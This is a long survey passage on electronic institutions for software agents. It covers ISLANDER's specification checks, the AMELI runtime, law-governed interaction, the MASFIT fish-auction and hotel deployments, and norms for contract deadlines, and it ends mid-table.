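ISLANDER also checks that every state in each protocol can be reached from the initial one and has a path to a final one, and that the labels use terms and roles from the dialogical framework. If the designer of the clock auction forgot the thirty-second limit, buyers could enter the contested state but no path would lead out of it, and ISLANDER would report the error.

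ISLANDER checks that the performative structure lets every role reach the scenes meant for it, that agents will not get stuck between scenes, and that they can always reach the exit. It also checks that agents can reach the scenes where the normative rules would require them to fulfil their obligations. If the designer had drawn no route from bidding to settlement, no winner could pay, and ISLANDER would detect the error before any real buyer encountered it. The check can show that Bel is able to reach the cashier, but not whether she has 130 euros or any reason to go.

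Two rules may conflict even if agents can follow each one on its own. For example, one rule might require an auction's winner to pay before she collects her item, while another requires her to collect it before she pays. In *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (2004), Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues propose a computational test for consistency, based on the dialogues that agents may hold.

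Huget and colleagues tried a more general technique, model checking, in which a program explores a system's possible runs and looks for one that violates a stated claim. Their tool translates an ISLANDER scene into a form that SPIN, an existing model checker, can process. They applied it to the admission scene of the fish auction, where a buyer sends a name and password and a member of staff accepts or refuses. A refused buyer may try again, and the scene ends when the staff announce that the auction has closed. For each of the scene's five states, the tool generates the claim that nobody can leave properly after reaching that state. The designer hopes SPIN will refute all five claims, because each refutation is an example of a successful exit.

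A refutation shows that an exit is possible, but agents may never use it. A buyer with the wrong password could keep asking, the staff could keep refusing, and the scene would still pass the check, because the staff could have closed it at any refusal. Huget and colleagues acknowledge that they check the structure of a scene and "not the agents involved".

### Where the checks stop

In their paper on the development tools, Arcos and colleagues describe the result of this stage as a "sound, unambiguous and correct specification" of the rules. But D'Inverno and colleagues later wrote that ISLANDER's checking is incomplete and hard to extend, because its programmers must build in each check by hand. They add that no automatic method can prove that a finished design has all the properties the model requires. A designer can test the rest manually. For example, they remove the auctioneer's exit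 from a fish auction scene and show that the design then violates the requirement that anyone who can enter a scene can reach a point where they can leave.

Mistakes survived even in their own published example, a fish auction. It lists its roles as auctioneer and buyer, but the bids come from a "bidder". A check of labels against roles should catch this. Another error is harder to find. The auctioneer may call a new price only if it is above the seller's reserve, yet the arc for declaring a winner requires a price at or below the reserve, so the auction as printed could never sell a fish. If the reserve is 40 and a buyer with enough credit accepts a price of 60, the scene moves to the state for declaring a winner and gets stuck there, because the condition fails and no other arc leads out. A check that follows only the arcs would miss this error, since the diagram does have a path to the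 final state. The check would also have to work out whether the conditions along that path can hold together.

Better software could find errors of that kind. Self-interested agents pose a different problem, because a specification deliberately leaves out how agents make decisions. Even if the clock auction passed every check, Ada and Bel could collude, as buyers in Fishmarket could. A seller could register a second agent as a buyer to push up the price, and a rule against one agent holding both roles would not reveal that the two agents have the same owner. Two stubborn bidders might raise the price from 120 to 130 euros one cent at a time, which takes a thousand bids. The five-euro minimum increment from the 2012 account would reduce that to two, but a designer has to foresee the problem to add the rule.

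In all these cases the agents send only valid messages, and the exit remains reachable. The problems depend on which permitted messages the agents choose to send. Arcos and colleagues rely on simulations with different populations of agents to investigate such problems, so the quality of the results depends on how well the designer guesses which agents will take part.

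## How AMELI runs an institution

ISLANDER exports a finished specification as a file in XML, a standard text format for structured data. The AMELI program reads this file and runs the institution. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues introduced the program in *AMELI* (2004) and call it "general purpose" because it can run any institution that ISLANDER can describe. An auction house can raise its minimum bid increment by loading a new file, without changing AMELI's code.

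Esteva and colleagues set six requirements for such a program. It must make it easy for agents to take part, enforce the institution's rules, and stop participants from disrupting the institution. It must accept agents written in any language and with any internal design, a requirement they call architectural neutrality. It must also interpret any specification and cope with large and changing numbers of agents.

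Neutrality limits how AMELI can enforce the rules. An agent may not contain, for example, a module that checks each action before the agent takes it, so AMELI has to do all the checking outside the agents.

### Governors and managers

The architecture has three layers. The outside agents form the top layer. AMELI is the social layer in the middle, and outside agents can reach each other only through it. The communication layer at the bottom delivers messages reliably and in order. It can use JADE, a common platform for agent software that can spread the work over several machines.

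The social layer consists of four kinds of agent, all belonging to the institution.

| Internal agent | How many | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Institution manager | One per running institution | Starts the institution, admits agents, creates new scenes, and keeps a record of all participants and scenes |
| Scene manager | One per running copy of a scene | Judges messages, keeps the scene's state, and lets agents in and out |
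| Transition manager | One per transition | Routes agents from one scene to the next |
| Governor | One per outside agent | Handles all communication between that agent and the institution, and tracks the agent's obligations |

An outside agent can communicate only with its governor, so Esteva and colleagues describe the governors as a public layer and the managers as a private one. The agent can make nine kinds of request: one to speak in a scene, three to enter the institution and move around it, and five for information, such as which scenes it can join next.

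Agents in the same scene can receive different information. Each can ask for the scene's current state and the list of participants, but the scene manager sends each message only to the governors of its addressees. Only an agent's own governor keeps track of its obligations, and it informs the agent when the agent acquires or fulfils one.

Governors have more information than the agents they serve. All the governors in a scene help the scene manager evaluate what agents do, so they share the scene's recorded details, including the amounts in earlier messages. In a scene with sealed bids, secrecy would therefore depend on the governors not passing these details on to their agents.

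### The execution state

The specification describes what may happen in an institution. While the institution runs, AMELI also needs a description of what has happened so far, which Esteva and colleagues call the execution state:

```
Ω = ⟨Ag, Σ, T, Obl⟩
```

Ag is the set of agents now in the institution, and Σ is the set of scene executions (running copies of scenes). T contains the transitions and the agents waiting in them, with the scenes each agent is trying to join and the role it would play there. Obl is the set of pending obligations. Each obligation has the form ⟨*ag*, ι, *s*⟩, which means agent *ag* must send message ι in scene *s*.

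Each scene execution has three parts of its own:

```
σ = ⟨ω, A, B⟩
```

Here ω is the current state of the conversation, A lists the agents present and their roles, and B holds the values set by earlier messages, such as the price of the last bid.

The institution changes from one execution state to the next through fourteen operations.

| Part of the institution | Operations |
|---|---|
| Institution | Admit an agent; remove an agent |
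| Performative structure | Create a scene execution; close one |
| Scene | Add agents; update the state after a valid message; update it after a time limit expires; let agents leave |
| Transition | Add agents; store a request to move; check who can move on; remove agents |
| Norms | Add obligations; remove fulfilled ones |

Only AMELI's internal agents can carry out these operations. An outside agent can ask its governor for an action that would lead to one, but cannot write to the execution state directly.

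### One bid in a double auction

Esteva and colleagues illustrate AMELI with a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Traders gather in a meeting room and tell a trade manager, a member of the market's staff, what they want to buy or sell. When enough of them are interested in the same commodity, the trade manager opens a trading room for it. In the paper's example run, one trading room had a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers. A buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros.

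BIGWire sends the bid to its governor. The governor first checks whether the message is in the right format, and answers "agree", "refuse" or "unknown". "Agree" means only that the governor will process the request. The governor then forwards the bid to the scene manager, which checks it against the arcs leading out of the scene's current state and the constraints on those arcs.

A bid for 0 units violates a constraint, so the scene manager rejects it. The scene's state and recorded details don't change, no other trader receives the bid, and BIGWire's governor reports that the action failed.

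Suppose BIGWire then bids for 10 units at 18 euros and the bid satisfies the constraints. The scene manager moves ω to the state at the end of the arc and adds the quantity and price to B. It sends the bid to the governors of the agents that BIGWire addressed, and the governors deliver it. BIGWire's own governor reports success.

Because B covers every offer in the room, the scene manager can apply rules that compare them. For example, a designer can specify that after a round of bids and offers, buyers may accept only the lowest offer.

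The scene manager is part of both the governance layer and the environment because it checks messages and keeps the shared state. Only the agents' runtimes are fully separate from the rest of the system.

### From the meeting room to a trading room

Before BIGWire could bid, it had to leave the meeting room, where it was a trader, and enter the trading room as a buyer. In AMELI, such a move involves all four kinds of internal agent if the trading room does not yet exist.

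The trader asks its governor to move it to the transition between the two rooms. The governor checks that the performative structure has an arc to that transition for the trader's role, then informs the meeting room's scene manager. Agents may leave a scene only when its conversation is in certain states, so the scene manager waits for one of them. It then pauses the scene and releases the trader, unless its departure would leave too few agents in that role.

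The trader is now in the transition and can ask its governor which trading rooms are open to it. It asks to enter one as a buyer. The governor passes the request to the transition manager, which refuses it if the specification does not allow that move. If agents must wait for each other at this transition, the transition manager holds the trader until the others are ready.

If the trading room is already running, its scene manager admits the trader at the next state where buyers may enter, unless the room is full. If the trader needs a new room, the institution manager creates one and starts a scene manager for it. The auction cannot begin until the minimum number of agents in each role has arrived. The run in the paper includes a second trading room where a trade manager is waiting alone for buyers and sellers.

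The trader keeps the same governor and the same list of obligations throughout. Each obligation names an agent, so a buyer cannot escape a debt by leaving the trading room and becoming an ordinary trader again.

### Blocked messages and recorded obligations

AMELI regiments most of an institution's rules. An agent cannot speak out of turn, send a message reserved for another role, break a constraint on an amount, enter a scene at the wrong moment, or take a route closed to its role. If it tries, its governor reports a failure and the execution state does not change.

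To track obligations in AMELI, each governor divides a norm into two rules and runs them in JESS, a program that applies if-then rules to a list of facts. The first rule detects the messages that create the obligation. For example, when a buyer accepts an offer, this rule records in the buyer's list that the buyer must pay. It also creates the second rule, which is filled in with the details of that sale and detects the payment. Once the buyer pays, the second rule removes the obligation and AMELI deletes the rule.

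If the buyer never pays, the second rule never applies and the obligation stays on the list. None of AMELI's fourteen operations imposes a fine. One removes an agent from the institution, but only after the agent has left every scene and transition. An entry in Obl also has no separate field for a deadline, so the list alone does not show whether a payment is overdue. A designer who wants nonpayment to have consequences has to build them into the scenes and the staff's duties.

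Another limit is that the governor's list of facts contains only the messages its own agent has sent or received, so an agreement between two agents cannot directly create a duty for a third. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Vasconcelos address this in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm Management in Multi-Agent Systems* (2007). In their example, a client hires a supplier in one scene and pays in another, and the supplier's workers, who took part in neither scene, must then do the job.

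AMELI+, an extension of AMELI, adds internal agents called normative managers, which hold rules that connect one scene to another. When the client pays, the payment scene's manager reports this to a normative manager, which creates an obligation to do the work and sends it to the work scene's manager. That manager then informs the workers' governors. AMELI+ can spread prohibitions in the same way, for example to stop a buyer who has run out of credit from making further offers.

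Norms from different scenes may conflict, so that an agent is both required and forbidden to do the same thing. According to García-Camino and colleagues, ruling out all such conflicts at the design stage is computationally intractable. In AMELI+, scene managers check for conflicts when a new norm arrives. If they find any, they either ignore the new norm or remove the older ones that conflict with it.

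### Actions that bypass the governors

AMELI's guarantees depend on every action the rules are meant to govern passing through the component that checks it, which security engineers call complete mediation. AMELI achieves this for messages inside the institution, because a message has no effect on the execution state unless the governors and managers accept it.

But AMELI doesn't control an agent's other connections. An agent that can open a communication channel to its governor can probably also open one to a rival, so buyers can still collude, as they could in Fishmarket.

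Actions in the physical world can bypass the governors too. In *Towards next generation coordination infrastructures* (2015), Rodriguez-Aguilar, Sierra and colleagues use "coordination infrastructure" as a general term for software like AMELI, and say it should also give agents access to sensors, machinery and outside services. The institution's rules could then cover a warehouse door that opens on the institution's command, but an agent's owner could still bypass them if he or she had a key.

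AMELI mediates agents' messages but cannot force an agent to send one, so a seller that doesn't reply can stall a scene unless the designer has set a time limit.

Finally, the governors must work as intended. Esteva and colleagues explain how AMELI protects an institution from erroneous messages, but do not discuss an agent that breaks into its governor or floods it with requests. In the 2004 design, a flood of properly formatted but invalid bids would reach the scene manager, because the governor forwards each bid to it for a decision. AMELI+ governors depend somewhat less on the scene manager because they can accept some messages themselves, but they still forward any message they cannot decide on.

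### Minsky's law-governed interaction

Naftaly Minsky and Victoria Ungureanu, computer scientists at Rutgers University, had already published a similar design in *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000). In their design, each agent in a group sends its messages through a trusted controller, and all the controllers apply the same explicit "law". Like AMELI, the controllers are general-purpose software that reads the rules from a separate text.

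The main difference is that an AMELI scene manager makes decisions using a record of the whole scene, while Minsky and Ungureanu's controller uses only the current event and a small record about its own agent, which the agent cannot alter.

In one example, many clients use the same database, and each has a budget of queries so that nobody can overload it. When a client sends a query, its controller checks that the budget is above zero, deducts one and forwards the query. Clients can also give each other part of their budgets. The giver's controller deducts the amount and the receiver's controller adds it, so the group needs no central record of budgets. In one version of the law, the giver gets the amount back if the transfer cannot be delivered.

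For this to work, both controllers must follow the same law. The sender's controller therefore attaches a hash of its law, a short fingerprint computed from the text, to every message it forwards. The receiver's controller accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own law.

Local decisions make it easier to serve a large group. Minsky and Ungureanu estimate that a central coordinator would need 2 milliseconds per message, so it could handle 500 messages per second for the whole group. The sender's local controller would need 1 millisecond per message, and the receiver's would need another. If *n* agents each had a controller and were equally busy, they could exchange up to 500*n* messages per second. These figures are projections; the experimental controllers of the time took 3.5 milliseconds per event.

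AMELI falls between the two. Each scene has its own manager, which receives every message in that scene and could become a bottleneck there. Because the messages all go to one manager, AMELI can easily apply rules that depend on several agents at once. A controller with information about only one buyer cannot determine which seller has made the lowest offer. Minsky and Ungureanu's system can handle such a rule by sending all the relevant messages to a coordinating agent, but it then loses much of the advantage of local decisions.

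Their obligations also do more than AMELI's. Each has a deadline and a consequence, which the controller carries out itself. Under one version of the database law, a client that makes no query for ten seconds loses its remaining budget, which the controller returns to the regulator who allocates the budgets. The client does not have to cooperate, but enforcement works only when software can produce the consequence, as with the automatic payments in the 2012 model of an institution.

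Minsky and Ungureanu also have a partial answer to agents that bypass their controllers. Nobody has to join a group, but the database can reject every query not sent under the law, so a client has to accept the controller unless it can get the data elsewhere. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) later proposed a framework that controls messages among all the components of a system and between them and the outside world.

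The 2000 paper mainly addresses accidental violations, such as those caused by a bug. If agents might break the law on purpose, somebody has to certify the controllers and the computers they run on, and the controllers have to sign their messages. The controllers also should not run on the agents' machines, where they would be as exposed to tampering as Fishmarket's interagents.

This protection removes most of the speed advantage of local control. On a long-distance network where an ordinary message takes about 100 milliseconds, Minsky and Ungureanu calculate that controllers on the agents' own machines would add only about 2% to the time. Controllers on distant trusted machines would add about 200%, because the message would make three long trips instead of one. If two agents shared a trusted controller, it would add about 100%, the same as a central coordinator.

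### Institutions without a central server

In their 2015 review, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues place AMELI in a third generation of coordination infrastructures. The first generation were programs built for a single application, such as the early electronic auction houses. The second provided general services for finding agents and delivering messages, as JADE does. Third-generation systems such as AMELI can also run whole organisations with roles and norms. But according to the review, designers of nearly all these systems still had to fix the rules before agents could enter.

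de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues wanted users to be able to set up institutions of their own while the system was running. In *Infrastructures to engineer open environments as electronic institutions* (2014), they give the example of a social network whose members form communities and choose the rules for each one. Running AMELI on a central server made this difficult. Somebody had to pay for the server, and users had to rely on whoever ran it. It might fail under heavy traffic, and some people might not want to upload their specifications for reasons of privacy or copyright.

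Their alternative runs AMELI on a peer-to-peer network, where the participating computers share the work. Each computer has a device manager, a new kind of internal agent. When the institution needs another governor or scene manager, the device managers choose a computer at random to run it. De Jonge and colleagues planned to replace this random choice with negotiation based on each computer's processing power and bandwidth. Users can also publish specifications and search for institutions to join. Each search goes to every device manager, so searching takes more work as the network grows.

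The communication layer is less secure in this version because a message may pass through several computers on its way. An agent inside the network could intercept and change other agents' messages. De Jonge and colleagues therefore keep the participating agents outside the network and connect each one directly to its governor.

This keeps the agents away from the traffic, but their owners may still have access to it. If a trader's computer is part of the network, it may be running another trader's governor or the manager of a scene in which the trader is bidding. Its owner might then be able to read the scene's record or alter the software that judges the bids. De Jonge and colleagues describe no equivalent of Minsky and Ungureanu's certified controllers. Their users therefore have to trust the owners of the computers that run the institution, some of whom may be competing against them,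 instead of the operator of a central server.

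## How an institution is designed, tested and deployed

ISLANDER and AMELI are two of the five tools in EIDE, the Electronic Institutions Integrated Development Environment. The other three help designers build agents, simulate an institution before it opens, and watch it while it runs. Arcos and colleagues describe the method behind the tools as top-down, because designers specify the organisation before the individual agents. In an open system, designers can settle only the rules in advance. Arcos and colleagues contrast the top-down method with most others of the time, which concentrated on the internal workings of each agent.

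### The development cycle

| Tool | What it takes in | What it gives out | What sends the designer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISLANDER | The designer's graphs and forms | A checked specification | A structural error, such as a scene that nobody can reach |
| aBUILDER | The specification and a drawing of how an agent should behave | The skeleton of an agent, in Java | |
| SIMDEI | The specification and one or more populations of test agents | Simulated runs | Behaviour that differs from what the designer expected |
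| AMELI | The specification and the messages of real agents | A running institution | |
| Monitoring tool | The events of a run under AMELI | A display of messages, movements and rejected actions | A problem in the live institution that calls for different rules |

aBUILDER can produce only a skeleton because a specification leaves out how agents decide. For the clock auction, it could generate a buyer that knows how to enter, ask for admission and place a bid. A programmer would still have to write the part that decides how much to bid. The same skeletons work in a simulation and in the real institution.

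SIMDEI runs on Repast, a general simulation toolkit. A designer could use it to see how a market behaves with many buyers and few sellers, and then with few buyers and many sellers. SIMDEI has no built-in standard for a good result, so the designer has to compare each run with their expectations. *Engineering Open Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, de la Cruz and colleagues, 2004) presents the cycle as a flowchart, with a separate decision after a failed simulation about whether to change the specification. That step is sensible because the fault may lie in the test agents rather than the rules.

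Once the specification passes, programmers finish the staff agents, such as the auctioneer and the cashier. The institution cannot open without them. Outside developers can then write their own agents, with or without aBUILDER.

The monitoring tool can show everything that happened in one scene, or follow one agent through all its scenes. It also shows the actions that AMELI rejected, so an operator can see what an agent tried to do. Designers can use the tool to test staff agents before the opening and to document fraud afterwards, and owners can study how their own agents performed. After this analysis, the flowchart has another decision about whether to change the specification.

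Agents can keep working without reprogramming after only some changes to an institution's specification, although Arcos and colleagues write that they are "ready to plug and play" once AMELI has the revised version. An agent that reads the minimum increment from the institution can carry on when the auction house raises it, but if the house adds a message that every buyer must answer, somebody has to reprogram the buyers.

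### The eight steps of social design

The flowchart shows which tool comes next, but not how to decide which roles and scenes an institution needs. In 2006, Sierra, Thangarajah and colleagues pointed out in *Designing Institutional Multi-Agent Systems* that nobody had written guidance on this, although the Barcelona group had plenty of experience. Carles Sierra came from that group, and his co-authors, at RMIT University in Melbourne, worked on Prometheus, a method for designing agent systems that ordinary software developers and undergraduates can follow. Together they added a Social Design phase to Prometheus, between its initial analysis and the design of the agents.

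The example is a small institution in which customers book flights and hotels. In the initial analysis, the designers identify the main roles (customer, travel agent and bank) and write scenarios for booking and paying. They also divide the goals into three kinds. Individual goals, such as the bank's goal of checking a customer's funds, belong to one role. Joint goals, such as finding a flight, belong to several roles. Social goals are those that the institution itself must help to achieve. Finally, the designers note that providers should be reliable, transactions should be safe, and unpaid bookings should stay open for three days.

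Social Design then has eight steps, which designers may repeat or interleave.

1. Define the roles and their relationships. Flight providers and hotel providers become two kinds of travel agent. The designers add a staff role, the reliability monitor, and bar its holder from ever being a travel agent or a customer.
2. List the scenes and the roles in each. Searching for a flight and searching for a hotel involve different information, so they stay separate. Booking works the same way for both, as does payment, so the designers need only one scene for each. An entrance and an exit bring the total to six.
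3. Connect the scenes. Customers may move back and forth between the two searches. Both kinds of provider do the same job in the booking scene, so the designers create a new role, booking provider, for them to take on there.
4. Write the protocol of each scene. In the hotel search, a customer sends a place, dates and a class of hotel, and the provider replies.
5. Define the vocabulary. "Booking" turns out to need two versions, one for flights and one for hotels.
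6. Decide what the institution must record. Each customer has a list of payments due. An accepted booking adds an entry and the bank's confirmation removes it. Customers can ask to make only those payments that are on their list.
7. Specify the norms. An agent that has made a booking may not leave the institution until it has paid.
8. Check that the design achieves every social goal.

In the fourth step, designers can easily overlook the choice of whether to let customers leave a scene while a request is waiting for a reply. All the customers of one hotel provider share a scene, which has only one current state, so if the designers forbid exits during the wait, one slow reply will keep every customer from leaving. Sierra and colleagues therefore let customers leave without an answer. Either version would probably pass ISLANDER's checks, since an exit remains reachable in both.

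The eighth step shows that nothing in the design makes providers reliable. Sierra and colleagues suggest a scene for complaints and a ban for providers that receive too many. That would encourage the kind of false reports that Ye and Steinhardt saw in their simulations. Sierra and colleagues also don't explain how the design would keep unpaid bookings open for three days. Under the norm in step seven, a customer who used the full three days would have to stay inside the institution the whole time.

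After these steps, the designers return to Prometheus and decide which roles each program should play. For example, one program can act as both flight provider and hotel provider, since those two roles never exchange messages. This phase takes less work than usual because the messages are already defined.

The method is useful as a record of how experienced designers think, but the travel institution is its only demonstration. Sierra and colleagues were still working on passing designs automatically between the Prometheus software and ISLANDER.

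### MASFIT and the real fish auctions

MASFIT (Multi-Agent System for Fish Trading) applied the institution to auctions at fishing ports. By the early 2000s many of these auctions had electronic clocks and bidding devices, but buyers still had to be in the hall, so a company that wanted fish from several ports had to send someone to each. *MASFIT*, by Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, describes a system that lets a buyer bid in several auctions at once through software agents.

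The project's commercial partner, AUTEC, supplied auction houses with bidding clocks and office systems. According to Noriega, the system had to leave bidding in the hall unchanged, apply the same conventions to online bidding, and let a remote buyer take part in every connected market at the same time. So the designers could not simplify the auction to suit software, the way Noriega had in Fishmarket.

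The institution joins the auction houses into a federation, with some scenes shared by all the houses and others specific to each one. Outside agents can only be buyers. The staff roles include admitters, a database manager, and an auction broker for each house.

| Scene | Copies running | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer admission | One | Staff admit buyer agents to the federation |
| Information | One | Buyers learn which houses are connected and look up past sales |
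| Auction admission | One per house | Staff check whether a buyer may bid at that house |
| Goods registration | One per house | Buyers hear about each lot as the house registers it |
| Auction room | One per house | Remote controls receive prices and bid |
| Auction results | One per house | Buyers learn the outcome |
| Remote control programming | One per buyer at each house | The buyer agent sends its bidding orders |

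Buyers must be admitted twice because each auction house wanted to keep control of its own customers. A person first registers with a house, which then authorises that person's agents.

In MASFIT, a remote control is a staff agent that bids for a buyer agent. The price falls four times a second, so a buyer agent in another town would have a quarter of a second to receive a price, decide and reply. Instead, the buyer agent sends its remote control a limit in advance. The remote control runs on a computer at the auction house and bids as soon as the price reaches or drops below the limit.

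The MASFIT driver, a new module in each house's existing system, links the institution to the physical auction. It passes lots and prices to an agent that represents the house inside the institution, and carries bids back to the hall.

Cuni and colleagues recorded a run with the auction houses of Tarragona and Vilanova. An agent called buyer2 was trying to buy four boxes of sardines from either port, for up to 12.50 euros. When Tarragona put a lot up for sale, buyer2 sent its remote control a limit of 12.50. Two rivals sent limits of 12 and 10. As the price fell, buyer2's remote control bid at 12.40, the first price called within its limit. It bought three boxes, so buyer2 still needed one more from either port.

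This arrangement solves the speed problem, but buyers must trust the auction house with their limits. A rival who learned that buyer2 would bid at 12.50 could wait until the price was just above that and take the lot. Cuni and colleagues do not discuss this risk.

The bidding rules are meant to give buyer agents the same information and bidding opportunities as people in the hall, but the agents still have an advantage. An agent can follow every port at once and search the records of past sales. Noriega remarks that the information comes too fast, and that there is too much of it, for human users.

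Most fish buyers do not write software, so MASFIT includes tools for making agents. A buyer fills in a shopping list, chooses a bidding strategy and enters transport costs, which lower the agent's bids at distant ports. Some strategies follow current prices, and others predict prices from similar past sales. The buyer can then train the agent on recorded auctions or connect it to a live auction where its bids do not count. Unlike recorded auctions, live training can test the agent's reaction time, but it cannot show how other buyers would have responded to the agent's bids.

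Little evidence of MASFIT's use has been published. Cuni and colleagues tested it with two auction houses at a time and compared two simple strategies in simulation. Some users checked whether the agents' bids were reasonable and whether the purchases met their expectations. In 2004 Cuni and colleagues wrote that the system was "entering commercial exploitation". In 2006 Noriega described a working system still in user tests, with commercial deployment waiting on AUTEC's business model. Neither account gives the number of buyers, the amount of fish sold or the effect on prices, so the claim that remote bidding would make the market more profitable for buyers and sellers remains a prediction.

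### Hotels run as institutions

A second application used institutions to organise work inside a company. *Enabling Intelligent Organizations* (Robles Pompa, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Noriega co-supervised, describes a hotel management system built by TCA, the software company Robles Pompa founded in 1982. TCA had more than three million lines of older code for hotels, hospitals and shops, and wanted to offer its products over the internet without rewriting them from scratch.

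Robles Pompa treats each hotel procedure as a small institution. One agent represents the receptionist and the form on the screen. Others represent pieces of existing code, which he calls business rules, and others give access to the database. An engine reads a script of scenes and permits only the messages that fit the current state.

Suppose a guest arrives without a reservation. The receptionist types the arrival and departure dates, and the engine calls a business-rule agent, which checks the dates and returns the length of the stay, eight nights. In the next scene, a business-rule agent assigns a room and only then enables the key that saves the reservation. When the receptionist presses the key, the agent issues a folio number (the guest's account number) and the database agent stores the record. Keeping the key disabled until the agent has assigned a room is a simple case of regimentation.

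The fish market needed an institution because its buyers were strangers. In the hotel, one organisation controls nearly all the agents, and the institution mainly coordinates the parts of a large program. Noriega points out that this control lets the designer write a simple rule stating the required outcome and rely on the organisation's own agents to work out the procedure in unusual cases. This would be unsafe with outside agents.

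Designers also have to decide how much to put in the institution. For example, either a script or a business rule could check that a guest leaves after arriving. Robles Pompa prefers to keep complicated logic in the business rules and to use the institution for events such as a key press or a completed field. This makes the scripts shorter, but it puts much of the hotel's policy in ordinary code, so checking the scripts cannot reveal mistakes in it.

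The system was much larger than the academic examples. It needed 25 complex scripts, hundreds of simpler ones and about 1,600 medium-sized business rules, and it had to work with equipment such as card readers and telephone exchanges. Ten engineers helped develop it. Robles Pompa reports that 80 hotels used the system and that it affected the daily work of about 800 employees. He calls the hotel version a first step towards one in which agents would play a larger part, so some features of his model may not have been in daily use.

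### What the specification leaves out

Noriega's *Fencing the Open Fields* compares Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online system for public purchasing, with MASFIT and an early version of the hotel work. Compranet had a prototype in 1995 and all its functions by about 2002. It doesn't require software agents, but suppliers may use them, for example to look for contracts. Noriega counts it as an electronic institution in a broad sense, because it sets and upholds the conventions for calls, bids and awards.

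The difficulties he describes arise mostly outside the software. An institution's messages need legal force, because without it a winning bid is only an entry in a database. Compranet got this force from public law. Once the system was running, the government rewrote its purchasing regulations to describe what the software did. MASFIT relied on contracts. The contracts between AUTEC and the auction houses made the software's rules binding and could include penalties for system failures. The contracts between the houses and the buyers required each buyer to provide a credit line or similar guarantee against default.

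It also matters who runs the institution. The Mexican government put Compranet under its Comptroller's Office, partly to give it unquestioned authority in a market prone to corruption. Noriega accepts that a single centre also concentrated the risk of technical and political failure. In MASFIT, AUTEC enforces the rules of the market and also supplies buyers with bidding agents. Few buyers could build their own agents, and without agents they would gain little from the virtual market. But a supplier that also enforces the rules could favour its own customers over buyers who bring their own software.

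Designers must then choose how strict to be. MASFIT admits any buyer with sufficient guarantees, whatever software the buyer uses, but the buyer's agent can then send only the permitted messages. This suits an auction, where the agent needs to decide little more than where to bid and how much. A public contract takes one to three months and involves questions of judgement, so Compranet leaves its users more discretion. It relies on published information, the opposing interests of buyers and suppliers, heavy penalties, and an authority that settles disputes.

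Noriega calls his understanding of these matters "tentative and unsystematic". He also warns that the Barcelona model's assumption of stable, repeated procedures leads to rules that are unnecessary in some settings and unacceptable in others.

### Evidence that the method works better

Arcos and colleagues claim that EIDE shortens development because AMELI already exists and only the participating agents need programming. They give no figures for time, cost or errors. MASFIT also needed other components, including a driver at each auction house, a database and tools for buyers. The saving is more plausible for a second or third institution, when a team already knows the tools and can reuse AMELI unchanged.

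The systems with the most reported use relied least on EIDE. Compranet's designers began work years before its tools existed. TCA wrote its own engine and simplified the Barcelona model by removing lists, functions and the history of values from earlier messages. MASFIT used ISLANDER and AMELI, and Arcos and colleagues credit both with a key role, but published accounts of it go no further than trials. Arcos and colleagues also describe experiments that a designer could run on a market with SIMDEI, but they report no results.

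Robles Pompa comes closest to a comparison with ordinary software engineering, drawing on the views of his engineers, the hotels and their employees. The advantages he lists include easier maintenance and a cleaner division of labour, since one person can design a form while another writes the business rules. But teams had to work harder to keep forms and rules consistent, and designers needed a deeper knowledge of the whole framework. Robles Pompa founded the company that sold the system, and he gives no measurements to support these opinions. TCA also moved its software to the web and centralised its maintenance in the same project, and these changes alone could explain several of the benefits.

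In a fair test, two teams would build the same market, one with EIDE and one with conventional tools, and evaluators would compare the time they took and the faults they left. Both teams would then have to change a rule after the market opened, since easier changes should be the clearest benefit of a separate specification.

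## When agents can break the rules

Suppose a buyer orders 100 units of a product and the supplier promises to deliver them by day 10, but they arrive on day 12. AMELI can reject an invalid message, but it cannot make the supplier deliver on time. An institution that covers this contract needs a way to detect late delivery and a rule for what happens next.

The Barcelona tools can do part of this. *Modeling Agent Institutions* (Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues) describes an addition to EIDE that lets designers write norms as if-then rules, separate from the scenes. An engine checks each message against these rules and takes corrective action if the message breaks one. But like AMELI's lists of obligations, the engine reacts only to messages, so it can miss a supplier who lets a deadline pass without sending one. Other research groups made promises and deadlines more central to their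 models.

### How a message becomes a sale

An institution needs a record of the sale before it can treat a delivery as late. The models that Fornara and colleagues compare all use the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts, such as 100 boxes standing in a warehouse, and institutional facts, such as the buyer's ownership of them. Constitutive rules, often called "counts as" rules, connect the two. At Blanes, for example, such a rule made "mine" count as a purchase.

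In *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996), Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot say that an agent has institutional power if its act, performed in the right role and circumstances, counts as creating a new institutional fact. Suppose a firm has given its purchasing agent the power to place orders. When that agent sends "order 100 units" and the supplier accepts, a sale exists. If the firm's stock-keeping agent sends the same message, it does not place an order, because the agent has the wrong role.

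An agent can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. If a firm has told its purchasing agent not to spend more than 500 euros and the agent places an order for 750, the agent has broken a rule, but the order still binds the firm. Otherwise the supplier would have to study the buyer's internal rules before accepting any order. In OCeAN, one of the models developed by Fornara and colleagues, an action without the necessary power is void, while an action with power but without permission takes effect and puts the agent in violation. A designer who wants to regiment a rule can therefore withdraw the power, while one who prefers to enforce it can withdraw only the permission.

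The delivery needs a "counts as" rule too. A lorry's arrival at the warehouse gate does not change the institution's records until an agent with the power to report deliveries reports it.

### ANTE and the patient buyer

ANTE is a platform from the University of Porto on which software agents negotiate and carry out contracts between businesses. *Monitoring Cooperative Business Contracts in an Institutional Environment*, by two of its developers, Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, describes a way to handle late performance modelled on the United Nations convention on international sales. Under the convention, a seller may still be able to remedy a missed delivery, and a buyer may grant extra time. A buyer may also refuse goods that arrive early, since storing them costs money.

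They write an obligation like this:

```
O_b,c(f, l, d)
```

Agent *b* has an obligation to agent *c* to bring about the fact *f* between the "liveline" *l*, which is the earliest acceptable time, and the deadline *d*. One example is a contract with four norms to supply goods at 7.5 per unit.

| Norm | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | The buyer places an order | The supplier must deliver between three and five days later |
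| n2 | The supplier has fulfilled its duty to deliver | The buyer must pay within 30 days |
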